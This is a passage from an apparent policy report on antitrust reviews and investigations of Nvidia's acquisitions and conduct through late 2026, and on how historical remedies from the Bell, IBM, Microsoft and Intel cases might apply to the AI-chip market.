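The European Commission considered these risks and cleared the deal without conditions in December 2019. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved it in April 2020, but only after Nvidia accepted several duties in the Chinese market. It had to:

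- keep supplying its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's equipment on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- let customers buy either product alone, without giving them worse prices or service for doing so;
- keep its GPUs working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment working with other companies' accelerators;
- protect the confidential information that competitors gave it to make their products compatible.

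The conditions were to last six years, after which Nvidia could apply to have them lifted. Ten years earlier, the FTC had placed similar duties on Intel, partly for Nvidia's benefit.

Europe's decision looks too lenient today. Mellanox had sales of about $1.3 billion in 2019, and Nvidia's networking sales were eleven times that in the quarter to April 2026 alone. But much of that growth came from products Nvidia developed later and from an AI boom that few people expected in 2019. Merger reviewers have to decide before a market has developed, so they will sometimes approve a deal that turns out to matter.

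In December 2024, SAMR began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the promises attached to the deal's 2020 approval. On September 15, 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both China's Anti-Monopoly Law and the terms of that approval. The announcement was only a few lines long and did not identify the condition or conduct at issue. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law "in all respects" and would keep cooperating.

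Nvidia may have breached a duty to keep supplying its best accelerators to China, but it could not fully honour that duty because US export rules have barred those sales since 2022. The timing of the case also suggests that China was using it as leverage. SAMR opened it a week after Washington tightened its chip export rules, and published the finding while the two governments were holding trade talks in Madrid. Nvidia may still have broken its other promises, since the export rules never required it to tie products or make them incompatible, but SAMR has given outsiders no evidence to judge by.

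In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. If China does so, its preliminary finding against Nvidia may never become final.

### The Arm deal

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licensed its processor designs to other companies, which used them in nearly every smartphone and increasingly in servers, cars and networking equipment. Many of these companies competed with Nvidia or expected to. They could safely show Arm their plans because Arm did not sell chips of its own.

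Authorities worried that Nvidia would have a reason to treat these licensees badly. Suppose Arm earns a $5 royalty on each networking chip that a licensee sells, while Nvidia earns $500 on each of its own. If Arm delays a new design and its licensees lose 200 sales, an independent Arm loses $1,000. If Nvidia owns Arm, the combined company recovers that $1,000 when two of the 200 sales go to Nvidia instead. Many licensees had long-term contracts that limited how far Nvidia could raise royalties, which is what the single-profit argument says it could have done instead. A delay would also have been harder to challenge than a price increase.

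Several authorities opposed the deal or examined it in depth:

- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported serious concerns in August 2021 and thought the promises Nvidia offered would not resolve them. The government ordered a fuller review that November, partly on national security grounds.
- The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021.
- The FTC sued in December 2021. It alleged harm in chips that help cars drive themselves, in networking chips for data centres, and in server processors for cloud companies. It also alleged that Nvidia would gain access to licensees' secrets and that Arm would stop developing ideas that conflicted with Nvidia's interests.

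Nvidia promised to keep Arm's licensing open to everyone and to invest more in Arm's designs. In February 2022, Nvidia and SoftBank, Arm's owner, abandoned the acquisition, citing "significant regulatory challenges". SoftBank kept Nvidia's $1.25 billion advance payment.

The FTC's allegations never reached a judgment, so nobody has proved that the merger with Arm would have harmed competition. Nvidia later designed its own server processors under an ordinary Arm licence, which weakens one argument for the merger because it suggests that Nvidia did not need to own Arm to use its technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did the same, and Arm became a listed company in 2023.

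### Run:ai

Nvidia's next contested purchase was much smaller. In April 2024 it agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's software divides a pool of GPUs among many jobs so fewer chips sit idle. Customers that use their GPUs more efficiently may need fewer, so some observers suspected that Nvidia wanted to suppress the product.

Nvidia did not have to notify the European Commission of its purchase of Run:ai because Run:ai's sales were too small. Italy's competition authority referred the deal to the Commission anyway, and Nvidia later challenged the Commission's right to review it in court. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. It thought that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in data-centre GPUs, but that Run:ai did not have a strong position in its own market and that customers had alternatives. Nvidia said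 it would release Run:ai's software as open source.

The Commission's view that Nvidia is probably dominant would not bind a court in a later case. It is still useful to a plaintiff, because the Commission reached it after questioning Nvidia's customers and competitors.

### The American investigation

In June 2024 newspapers reported that the two US antitrust agencies had divided responsibility for the AI industry, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia. That September Bloomberg reported that the department had sent the company a subpoena. Nvidia denied receiving one, though the department can also demand documents by other means before it sues. The company said it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever suited them best.

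The investigation outlasted the Biden administration. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting from October 2026, describes it as a routine inquiry led by Justice Department staff. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales methods, and whether the company put improper pressure on customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, relays a November report by the news site Semafor that listed three Justice Department matters possibly involving Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation.

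Most of what is known about the investigation comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Nvidia has confirmed some of it, disclosing in its filings that regulators in the United States, Europe, Britain, China and South Korea have asked about its GPU sales, allocation of supply and investments in AI developers. These inquiries do not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong, and the Justice Department has not accused it of anything in court.

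#### Larger allocations for loyal buyers

According to 鲍, officials are trying to find out whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of its main chips, which are scarce, if they also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors, which are chips for running AI models. This is the most serious of the reported questions.

Such an offer could shut out competing sellers of network equipment. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 GPUs and expects to make a $5,000 profit on each. Nvidia offers it 8,000, or all 10,000 if it also buys Nvidia's network switches. The extra 2,000 GPUs would bring the company $10 million in profit, so a competitor with equally good switches would have to charge over $10 million less than Nvidia to win the order.

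Courts usually test loyalty rebates by comparing prices with costs. Nvidia would probably pass that test, because it rewards the customer with supply instead of a discount. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the arrangement is a tie. Networking equipment and GPUs look like separate products, since customers can buy switches from several other companies. It would be harder to show that Nvidia forced customers to buy both. If the smaller GPU allocation was a realistic option, the offer resembles bundling, which is easier to defend. If a customer that declined the networking equipment would have received almost no GPUs, the offer comes close to a refusal to sell GPUs alone.

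Nvidia could also have an innocent explanation. It increasingly sells complete racks that combine GPUs and networking, so customers that order the most GPUs will tend to buy the most networking too. To test this, investigators would have to compare customers that ordered similar numbers of GPUs and were equally ready for delivery, but chose different network suppliers.

#### The Groq licence

In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, but Groq remained a separate company. Those hired included Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had earlier said that customers feared retaliation from Nvidia.

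Reports disagree about the price of the Groq deal. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion, while Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, gives $20 billion. The larger figure matches what a Groq investor told reporters when the deal was announced. The difference hardly matters legally, because an outright purchase at either price would have been more than a hundred times the federal notification threshold.

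The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review. According to Reuters, the department began investigating soon after the deal's announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that Nvidia's statement defends the deal's result without explaining its structure.

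A company that buys an exclusive patent licence may have to notify the authorities, because it acquires something the seller can no longer offer to others. A non-exclusive licence normally requires no notification, and neither does hiring people. However, the rules require officials to disregard any arrangement meant to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal.

On this view, the department would ask what Groq could still do after December 2025. Groq could license its technology to others, but it had lost its founder and other leading staff to Nvidia, the company it was trying to challenge. Stanciuc thinks the case would be difficult because antitrust law generally requires a change of control. Some countries' merger rules do, but section 7 of the Clayton Act also covers the purchase of part of a company's shares or assets, as du Pont's stake in General Motors showed. In 2024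 Britain's competition authority treated a similar arrangement as a merger, after Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its technology. The authority cleared the deal because it saw little harm to competition.

Even a win for the department might not deter others. The penalty for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day, so a year's violation would cost Nvidia roughly $19 million, or about 0.1% of the lower reported price. Reuters adds that the department is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Undoing it would also be hard, because a court cannot order engineers to return to their former employer.

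#### SchedMD and Hugging Face

Nvidia also bought SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, in December 2025. Slurm is an open-source program that decides which jobs run on which machines in a supercomputer. Many large laboratories use it, including some that do national security work. The Justice Department has asked about the purchase, 鲍 reports, and AI specialists have worried about losing open access to Slurm. Nvidia has promised to keep the software open.

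Slurm's existing code is open source, so Nvidia could not take it away. If Nvidia neglected competitors' chips, users could continue developing their own version, but they would need engineers who know the program well, and many of those now work for Nvidia.

Hugging Face is a much larger purchase. Developers use its website to share AI models and data, and its software runs the models on various chips. Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reported the announcement in September 2026. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, breaks the price down into $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to retain employees. The site holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 data sets, and has over 18 million users.

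According to Stan, officials are asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site against competitors. These questions come from Reuters' two unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions.

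Nvidia could harm a competitor without removing anything from the site. It could test each new model on its own chips first, show the Nvidia version most prominently, and take longer to fix faults that affect AMD's chips. Each of these choices would be easy to justify on its own. Many developers would then find that a model worked immediately on Nvidia's hardware but took some effort to run on other chips. Nvidia would also see which models and tools were becoming popular, and perhaps which other chips developers were preparing to use.

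Hugging Face is a weaker bottleneck than Bell's local exchanges were. Developers can copy a model's files and publish them elsewhere, and they might leave if the site's owner neglected other companies' chips. Its main advantage is that developers already look there. Nvidia has described the purchase as a way to strengthen open models against closed ones such as OpenAI's. It says the platform will stay open and continue to support other chipmakers and cloud companies, but nobody could enforce that promise in court unless the Justice Department made it part of a consent decree.

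By October 29 the department had not announced a challenge, and 方 reports that no "second request" had become public. A second request is a demand for more documents that prevents the companies from closing until they comply and a further waiting period passes. Companies don't always disclose these requests, so one may have been issued without becoming public. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it has been discussing either acquiring Reflection AI, a developer of open models, or increasing its investment in the company.

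### The French case

France's competition authority searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In mid-2024 it warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in a study of competition in generative AI. News outlets reported that summer that it was expected to become the first authority to bring antitrust charges against the company.

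Two years later, Umberto Berkani, the authority's general rapporteur, told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In France, the general rapporteur heads the investigation staff, and a separate board makes the decision. The staff can close the case without charges. If they bring formal objections instead, Nvidia can answer them in writing and at a hearing before the board rules, so a decision can still come a year or more after the investigation ends.

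The case remained open in late October 2026, according to Stan. The authority has not said publicly what conduct it might charge. Its study identifies possible problems in the industry but does not establish that any company broke the law. A French antitrust fine can reach 10% of a group's worldwide sales. For Nvidia, that would have been more than $20 billion based on its sales in the year to January 2026, though authorities rarely impose fines near the limit.

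### The separate inquiry into chips reaching China

Much of the news about Nvidia in November and December 2026 concerned export controls rather than antitrust. Congress is investigating how the company's advanced chips reached China despite US restrictions, and in particular its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November amid reports about his private life, including reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). On December 3, he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on oversight of export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

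Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In his written statement, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them there. House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors.

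Export-control and antitrust inquiries could place conflicting demands on Nvidia. Export officials want it to scrutinise its customers and turn away suspicious ones, while antitrust officials want to know whether it treats similar customers differently. If Nvidia had stopped supplying a customer that also bought AMD's chips, it might say it had doubts about where its own chips would end up. Investigators would have to check whether it had recorded those doubts at the time.

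The hearings also showed how closely the administration follows Nvidia. President Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and Huang testified that the president had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats have opened their own investigation of the administration's dealings with the company. When reporters asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. None of this proves political interference in the antitrust investigation, and 鲍 found no sign that Trump was directly involved. But Trump calls Nvidia's chief executive a "National Treasure" and may be reluctant to let his Justice Department sue the company.

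### Merger review and conduct cases compared

| Matter | Began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox purchase | March 2019 | Cleared; China imposed conditions | 13 months |
| Arm purchase | September 2020 | Abandoned after challenges | 17 months |
| Run:ai purchase | April 2024 | Cleared in Europe | 8 months |
| French conduct case | September 2023 | Still open in October 2026 | over 3 years |
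| US conduct investigation | 2024 | Still open in November 2026 | over 2 years |
| Chinese inquiry into Mellanox conditions | December 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach | 9 months to that finding |

The merger periods in the table run from the announcement to the last major decision or the end of the deal. They include the time the companies spent preparing, so the reviews themselves were shorter.

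Merger review was faster than monopolization litigation partly because delay hurt Nvidia, which had to offer concessions, wait or give up. The Arm deal also needed approval in several jurisdictions, any of which could have blocked it, whereas a monopolization case has to succeed in a particular court and then on appeal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to conduct cases, which should take longer because investigators have to find evidence of what a company actually did, while merger reviewers predict harm. Most of the Nvidia deals that regulators reviewed also went through. The Arm deal was unusually easy to challenge because so many powerful companies depended on Arm's designs and objected to the sale.

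Investigations may influence Nvidia before they produce a decision, much as the fear of a lawsuit influenced IBM. Nvidia promised to keep the products of Run:ai, SchedMD and Hugging Face open, and it opened NVLink to some makers of custom chips. But it had commercial reasons for all of these steps, since open software that runs well on its GPUs helps sell them, so it is hard to tell how much official scrutiny mattered.

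The Groq licence shows a larger weakness in merger review. If a company can obtain a competitor's technology and leading engineers without notifying anyone, officials can only investigate afterwards and cannot make the buyer wait. They can still delay the Hugging Face purchase, but the Justice Department will probably have to sue by mid-2027 if it wants to stop the deal before it closes.

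## Whether past remedies would work on AI chips

Proposals for remedies in the AI-chip market have so far come from law professors, policy researchers and the trade press. Most resemble remedies that courts or regulators imposed on Bell, IBM, Microsoft or Intel. A judge could order some of them after finding that Nvidia had illegally maintained a monopoly. Others would need a new law because they would apply to a company that had not broken existing law.

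### Licensing CUDA and NVLink

*In GPU We Antitrust*, a thought experiment in the trade publication The Next Platform, considers a court order requiring Nvidia to open CUDA's source code or license it cheaply for other companies' chips. It also considers compulsory licences for NVLink, which connects Nvidia's GPUs. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants Congress to require chip makers to make their software platforms, including CUDA, interoperable. He designed his plan for use after a collapse in AI investment.

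Under *Trinko*, a court could not make Nvidia share CUDA merely because competitors need it. The court would first have to find a violation, such as tying network equipment to scarce GPUs, and then conclude that licensing would help undo the damage. Besides permission to copy the code, competitors would need the right to adapt CUDA's libraries to their own chips, the tests Nvidia uses to check that results are correct, and new versions as soon as Nvidia's customers got them. The order would also have to cancel the licence term that forbids decompiling the output of CUDA's tools for use on other chips.

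Bell's free patents did little for rival telephone makers because Bell controlled the buyers. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers but controls few of them, so a rival chip that ran CUDA programs well could find buyers, as copiers made under Xerox's patents did. However, a patent describes an invention once, while Nvidia keeps rewriting CUDA's routines for new chips. Code tuned for Nvidia's hardware may also run slowly on AMD's until AMD's engineers rework it. Nvidia could evade the order by putting its best new routines in a separately named product, or by moving them from software into the chip. IBM's 1956 decree had a similar gap, since it made IBM share manufacturing drawings for tabulating machines but not for computers.

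A free licence could also weaken the software it covers. The Next Platform estimates that 75% of Nvidia's employees work on software, which brings in perhaps 1% of its revenue, so chip sales pay their wages. If AMD could use their work without sharing the cost, it could undercut Nvidia, and Nvidia would have less reason to improve CUDA. A reasonable royalty would ease this problem, though a court might have to set it. The benefit of a licence is probably shrinking too, because AI coding agents can already do much of the work of moving programs to other chips.

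### Publishing interfaces

A narrower order would let Nvidia keep the code but require it to publish the interfaces through which its GPUs, network switches and software exchange data. Competitors would need this information early enough to design compatible parts. The closest precedents are IBM's 1984 undertaking to the European Commission and the yearly notices about PCI Express that Intel had to send Nvidia.

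Intel's notices could be short because PCI Express was already a public standard, while Microsoft took years to write its protocol documents. Nvidia changes its racks almost every year, so documents that arrived two years late would describe equipment few customers still wanted. A stricter order could bar Nvidia from shipping a new rack until outside engineers had built something that worked with it, but customers would have to wait too.

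The OECD advises caution about setting standards early, because doing so may entrench the dominant supplier's system. If every chip maker could use NVLink, for example, AMD and Intel might stop developing UALink, their open alternative. The OECD suggests that governments could instead support open-source technologies, which might later become the basis for common standards.

### Separate prices for chips, software and networking

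The Next Platform also describes a hypothetical court order requiring Nvidia to charge separately for its software, at a price that reflects the software's value. Nvidia already charges $4,500 per GPU per year for one package, AI Enterprise, but includes most of its software with the hardware. To win such an order, a plaintiff would have to show that chips and software are separate products and that selling them together harms competition.

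Nvidia could easily comply with an order to sell its chips and software separately while giving buyers little reason to decline the software. Suppose a GPU with its software costs $30,000. Nvidia could price the chip at $29,700 and the software at $300, so a buyer who declined the software would save only $300. Microsoft used this method when the European Commission required it to offer a version of Windows without a media player. To prevent this, a court would have to set a minimum price for the software, which would mean deciding how to divide the cost of engineers who work on both products.

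IBM's unbundling probably sped up the growth of independent software companies, but their programs ran on IBM's computers, and IBM kept its lead in hardware. Pricing CUDA separately would likewise help companies that write software for Nvidia's chips more than companies that make competing chips. Separate pricing could do more in networking, where customers can already buy switches from other suppliers. An order requiring it there would also need to bar Nvidia from basing a customer's share of scarce GPUs on which switches the customer bought.

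A harsher version would ban Nvidia from selling complete servers and clusters. This would protect server makers and network suppliers from bundling, but it would also remove a product that some customers prefer because one company has made all the parts work together.

### Equal treatment in a shortage

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes requiring chip designers and foundries to serve customers equally, at least until chips become easier to get. Congress could impose this duty on every supplier. A court could impose it on Nvidia only after finding a violation, such as punishing customers for buying elsewhere. Nvidia could also accept the duty in a settlement, much as Intel agreed in 2010 not to punish customers this way.

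Any such rule would have to define equal treatment. If Nvidia can fill only half its orders and must give every buyer the same proportion, a company that needs 10,000 chips will order 20,000. If Nvidia must serve buyers in the order they applied, chips will go to data centres that have no electricity yet. A workable rule would probably let Nvidia rank customers by published criteria, such as the date of the order and the readiness of the building, and require it to record its reasons for each exception.

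Nvidia could still favour a customer with early samples or better engineering support. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes the same problem in AI services, where a provider can slow down a competitor's requests without changing its prices. It suggests that auditors could compare similar customers and flag differences of more than 15% that last a week and have no documented reason. This works for services that handle millions of requests, but chip deliveries provide much less data. If five of forty large customers also bought from AMD and waited an average of 12 weeks for Nvidia chips while the rest waited 10, the difference could be due to chance.

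Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that equal-treatment rules are hard to enforce and that customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. The OECD doubts that duties designed for telephone networks suit such fast-changing technology, and asks how anyone would define "fair" and "reasonable" when research costs so much. An equal-treatment rule would still make it riskier for a supplier to threaten customers explicitly, and would create records that investigators could use later. Nobody has measured whether the version applied to Intel changed how it allocated chips.

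### Separating chip makers from their customers

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that separation rules could bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Ramzanali, in a more detailed plan, would have Congress ban suppliers from investing in their own customers if such investments help cause an AI crash. He would also forbid companies that develop AI from owning data centres or designing chips, a rule he compares with the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in dozens of AI companies.

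In the United States, the Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they held a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer this kind of rule where it is practical, because a regulator only has to check what a company owns. Without a new statute, the government could challenge Nvidia's share purchases under section 7 of the Clayton Act, as it challenged du Pont's stake in General Motors, but it would have to prove the likely harm from each purchase.

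A ban on owning shares would be easy to get around. Nvidia could still support a customer by guaranteeing its debts, renting back its unused capacity or letting it pay for chips later. It could also license a competitor's technology and hire its staff, as it did with Groq. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". A statute would therefore have to cover financial support in general, but it would then also cover ordinary trade credit.

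Ramzanali argues that a ban would not deprive AI of funding, because Nvidia would pay its profits out to shareholders, who might reinvest them more widely. Some shareholders would, but they might not accept the risks that Nvidia takes to sell more chips. The smaller cloud companies Nvidia supports could then struggle to borrow, which would leave more of the world's chips with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

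His wider separation would also affect Nvidia's competitors. Google's owner, Alphabet, would have to give up its cloud business and its chip designers. An independent company selling TPUs to everyone could become a serious rival to Nvidia, but its engineers would no longer work for the same company as the researchers who use their chips. The Bell breakup increased innovation after the local companies stopped buying mainly from an affiliate. Nvidia's customers already choose their own suppliers, so separating Nvidia from them would probably achieve less.

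Another suggestion is to split Nvidia's data-centre business from its graphics business for games and workstations. The Next Platform lists this among possible orders, but notes that such splits can be easy to carry out yet fail to address the conduct that regulators object to. The new data-centre company would have the same chips, software and customers. Any breakup would also require the proof of causation that Judge Mehta found lacking in the Google search case.

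### The case for regulating AI chips as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman make the fullest argument for applying utility law to AI. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, AI models, and applications. Hundreds of companies make applications, but all of them depend on a few suppliers in the layers below. Those suppliers can charge high prices, favour their own products, copy their customers' ideas and make switching expensive. If a supplier fails, everything that depends on it may fail too. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that concentration widens inequality and gives a few companies too much political influence.

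They do not think antitrust law can handle this alone, partly because of rulings such as *Trinko* and *linkLine*. Each lawsuit deals with one company after the harm has occurred, and by the time it ends the market may have changed in ways a court cannot reverse. Private companies hesitate to sue suppliers they need. Judges also know less about technology than a specialist agency does, and precedents are harder to revise than regulations.

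They answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the industry's structure stays the same even as its products change. Nvidia's history supports them. The Next Platform estimates that the company has had over 85% of the market for data-centre GPUs since 2008, through many generations of chips. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that governments know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they understand it, the industry is too powerful to control. They would still wait where the right answer is unclear. For example, they would not yet separate chip making from cloud computing, because combining the two may have benefits.

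They also reject the claim that regulation must slow innovation, because investors avoid funding start-ups in markets that a dominant company might enter and crush. They expect equal-treatment rules to help companies that build on AI, just as rules that made internet carriers treat all services alike helped new internet businesses grow.

A shorter version by Sitaraman and Narechania, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, adds entry licences and a duty to serve. Regulators have used the two together to get electricity to rural homes, since open competition would draw suppliers towards city customers, who are cheaper to serve. For AI, Sitaraman and Narechania suggest licensing models and cloud companies, perhaps to check safety or to make sure companies know who their customers are. Licensing chip sellers could easily protect Nvidia, just as Ohio's telephone commission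 protected existing companies from cheaper newcomers.

Supporters of treating chips as a utility want narrower rules than their argument could justify. Ramzanali says chips have the features of a traditional utility because they are essential to other products, come from very few suppliers and are hard for newcomers to make. But he asks only for equal treatment and interoperability, and Narechania and Sitaraman ask chip suppliers only for equal service during a shortage. All three list price control as an available tool, but none explains how an agency would set the price of a GPU.

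Such a remedy would need Congress to act. Existing rules for digital markets in Europe and elsewhere would not help much, because governments designed them for online platforms, and the OECD notes that they mostly do not cover hardware.

### What price control would involve

Rate-of-return regulation was workable for AT&T partly because the company's equipment lasted for decades and demand for calls was fairly predictable. A chip designer, by contrast, spends its money on research for products that sell for a year or two.

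Suppose a new GPU costs $20 billion to develop and $7,500 each to make. If Nvidia sells 4 million, it must charge $12,500 a chip to break even, including $5,000 for development. If it sells only 2 million, it must charge $17,500. A regulator setting the price before the chip went on the market would have to guess the sales. If Nvidia also spent $20 billion on a design that failed, the regulator would have to decide whether the successful chip's buyers should pay for it. Refusing would discourage risky research, but Nvidia would have less reason to avoid waste if the regulator always agreed.

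The Bell formula would also distort Nvidia's choices. Nvidia owns few factories, so a percentage return on its plant would allow little profit. It might respond by buying factories it does not need, the over-investment that Averch and Johnson predicted. Overcharging between affiliates, as with Western Electric, would be a smaller problem because TSMC is independent and Nvidia gains nothing from overpaying it.

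A price cap would not create more chips during a shortage. If buyers would pay $30,000 for a GPU and the regulator capped it at $12,500, cloud companies that got one could still rent it out at market rates and keep the difference. The regulator would have to decide who got chips, and perhaps control cloud prices as well. A duty to serve would also have limits, because Nvidia cannot make more GPUs unless its foundry and memory suppliers expand.

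### High returns and new rivals

Opponents of regulation rely partly on the reasoning in *Trinko* that the prospect of monopoly profits encourages companies to take risks. This is a good argument against price control, which would limit those profits directly, but a much weaker one against requiring equal treatment of customers. Under that rule, Nvidia could still charge what customers would pay, but could not use delivery dates to punish them. The argument is stronger against an order to license CUDA than against equal treatment, but weaker than against price control, and the order's effect on research would depend on the royalty.

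Critics also argue that competitors will solve the problem before regulators do. In the Adam Smith Institute's *It's successful! Quick, regulate it!*, Tim Worstall compares AI with cryptocurrency mining, where miners moved from ordinary processors to Nvidia's GPUs and then to chips that performed only the calculations they needed. He expects the high price of AI chips to draw investors into specialised designs faster than any bureaucracy could act. The economists Hagiu and Wright, cited by the OECD, argue that large technology companies will keep entering one another's markets because each wants the products it buys from others to become cheap and interchangeable. They think at least seven major companies could eventually operate at several levels of the AI industry.

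Google, Amazon and others now use specialised chips on a large scale, but this has not yet brought Nvidia's profits down. The Next Platform guessed that Nvidia's dominance might peak in its 2025 and 2026 financial years, yet the company's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was about twice that of a year earlier. Flexible chips are also more valuable in AI than in mining, because AI methods keep changing while mining uses one fixed calculation. The shortage makes Nvidia's current profits a poor test of whether specialised chips can weaken its position, because even a weaker seller can charge high prices when customers cannot get enough chips. If prices stay this high after supply catches up, the argument for waiting will look much worse.

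### Court cases and chip generations

Nvidia released its A100 chip in 2020 and its successor, the H100, in 2022, and now releases a new design almost every year. The table compares that pace with the time from complaint to working remedy in earlier cases. The last column shows how many chip generations would fit in that time, first at one every two years and then at one a year.

| Case | Complaint | Working remedy | Years | Chip generations |
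|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, discounts and GPUs | 2009 | 2010 | 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Intel, technical information | 1998 | 1999 | 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Xerox patents | 1972 | 1975 | 3 | 1.5–3 |
| IBM tabulating machines | 1952 | 1956 | 4 | 2–4 |
| Microsoft, conduct rules | 1998 | 2002 | 4.5 | 2–4.5 |
| Google search | 2020 | 2025, details still in dispute | 5 | 2.5–5 |
| Bell patents | 1949 | 1956 | 7 | 3.5–7 |
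| Bell breakup | 1974 | 1984 | 9 | 4.5–9 |
| Microsoft, usable protocol documents | 1998 | about 2008 | 10 | 5–10 |
| IBM computers | 1969 | none; dropped in 1982 | 13 | 6.5–13 |

The four quickest remedies were all settlements that did not change the company's ownership. The table leaves out the years before the complaint, which also matter. The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since 2024 without suing. According to UNN's *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (2026), the department's inquiry concerns Nvidia's activities and partnerships rather than possible crimes.

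Some remedies would still be useful after a slow case. CUDA has existed since 2006, and a licence to it granted in 2031 might still help competitors if developers were still using CUDA. But a court that took five years could not set the price of chips that had already been sold or decide who should have received them. An allocation rule would be most useful if a settlement or statute imposed it within the next year, while chips are still scarce.

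### Foreign suppliers, powerful customers and a strategic company

Bell's network was in the United States, and so was nearly everyone who built or used it. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan, on memory mostly from South Korea, and indirectly on ASML's machines from the Netherlands. An American court could limit how much foundry capacity Nvidia reserves, but it would be much harder for the court to make TSMC build another factory or sell the freed capacity to AMD.

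US law reaches foreign companies that harm American buyers. The OECD describes a memory-chip cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002. Samsung paid the US government $300 million for its part, Hynix (now SK Hynix) paid $185 million, and Samsung executives went to prison. But punishing a secret agreement is simpler than supervising a foreign factory's prices every year. Congress has tried to move some production to the United States with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor programmes. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such subsidies can entrench leading companies unless officials deliberately support smaller ones.

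Unlike Bell's subscribers, who could not build a telephone network, Nvidia's largest customers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, design their own chips. They can bargain for themselves and already have engineers to move their software off CUDA. Small cloud companies, universities and start-ups need protection more. An allocation rule could help them directly, while a CUDA licence would help them only if AMD or another supplier used it to offer cheaper chips. The large customers could also complicate an equal-treatment rule, because Nvidia would have to supply scarce GPUs to Google while Google sold competing TPUs.

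The government treats Nvidia as a strategic asset. The company has become the world's most valuable (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). President Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia until aides told him this would be "very hard" and that competitors would need years to catch up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Nvidia Breakup But Was Told It Would Be 'Hard'* (2025). Nvidia could expect the kind of help the Defense Department gave Bell and Qualcomm if officials believed a remedy would strengthen Chinese chip makers.

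Trade policy can also conflict with a duty to treat customers equally. The proposed GAIN AI Act would make chip makers fill American orders before foreign ones, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Opposes GAIN AI Act as Congress Seeks to Prioritize U.S. Access*. Nvidia called the bill unnecessary, saying it already put American customers first. Even if the bill fails, an equal-treatment rule would need exceptions for export controls, and Nvidia could try to use those exceptions to excuse other favouritism.

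### Oversight of AI and concentrated power

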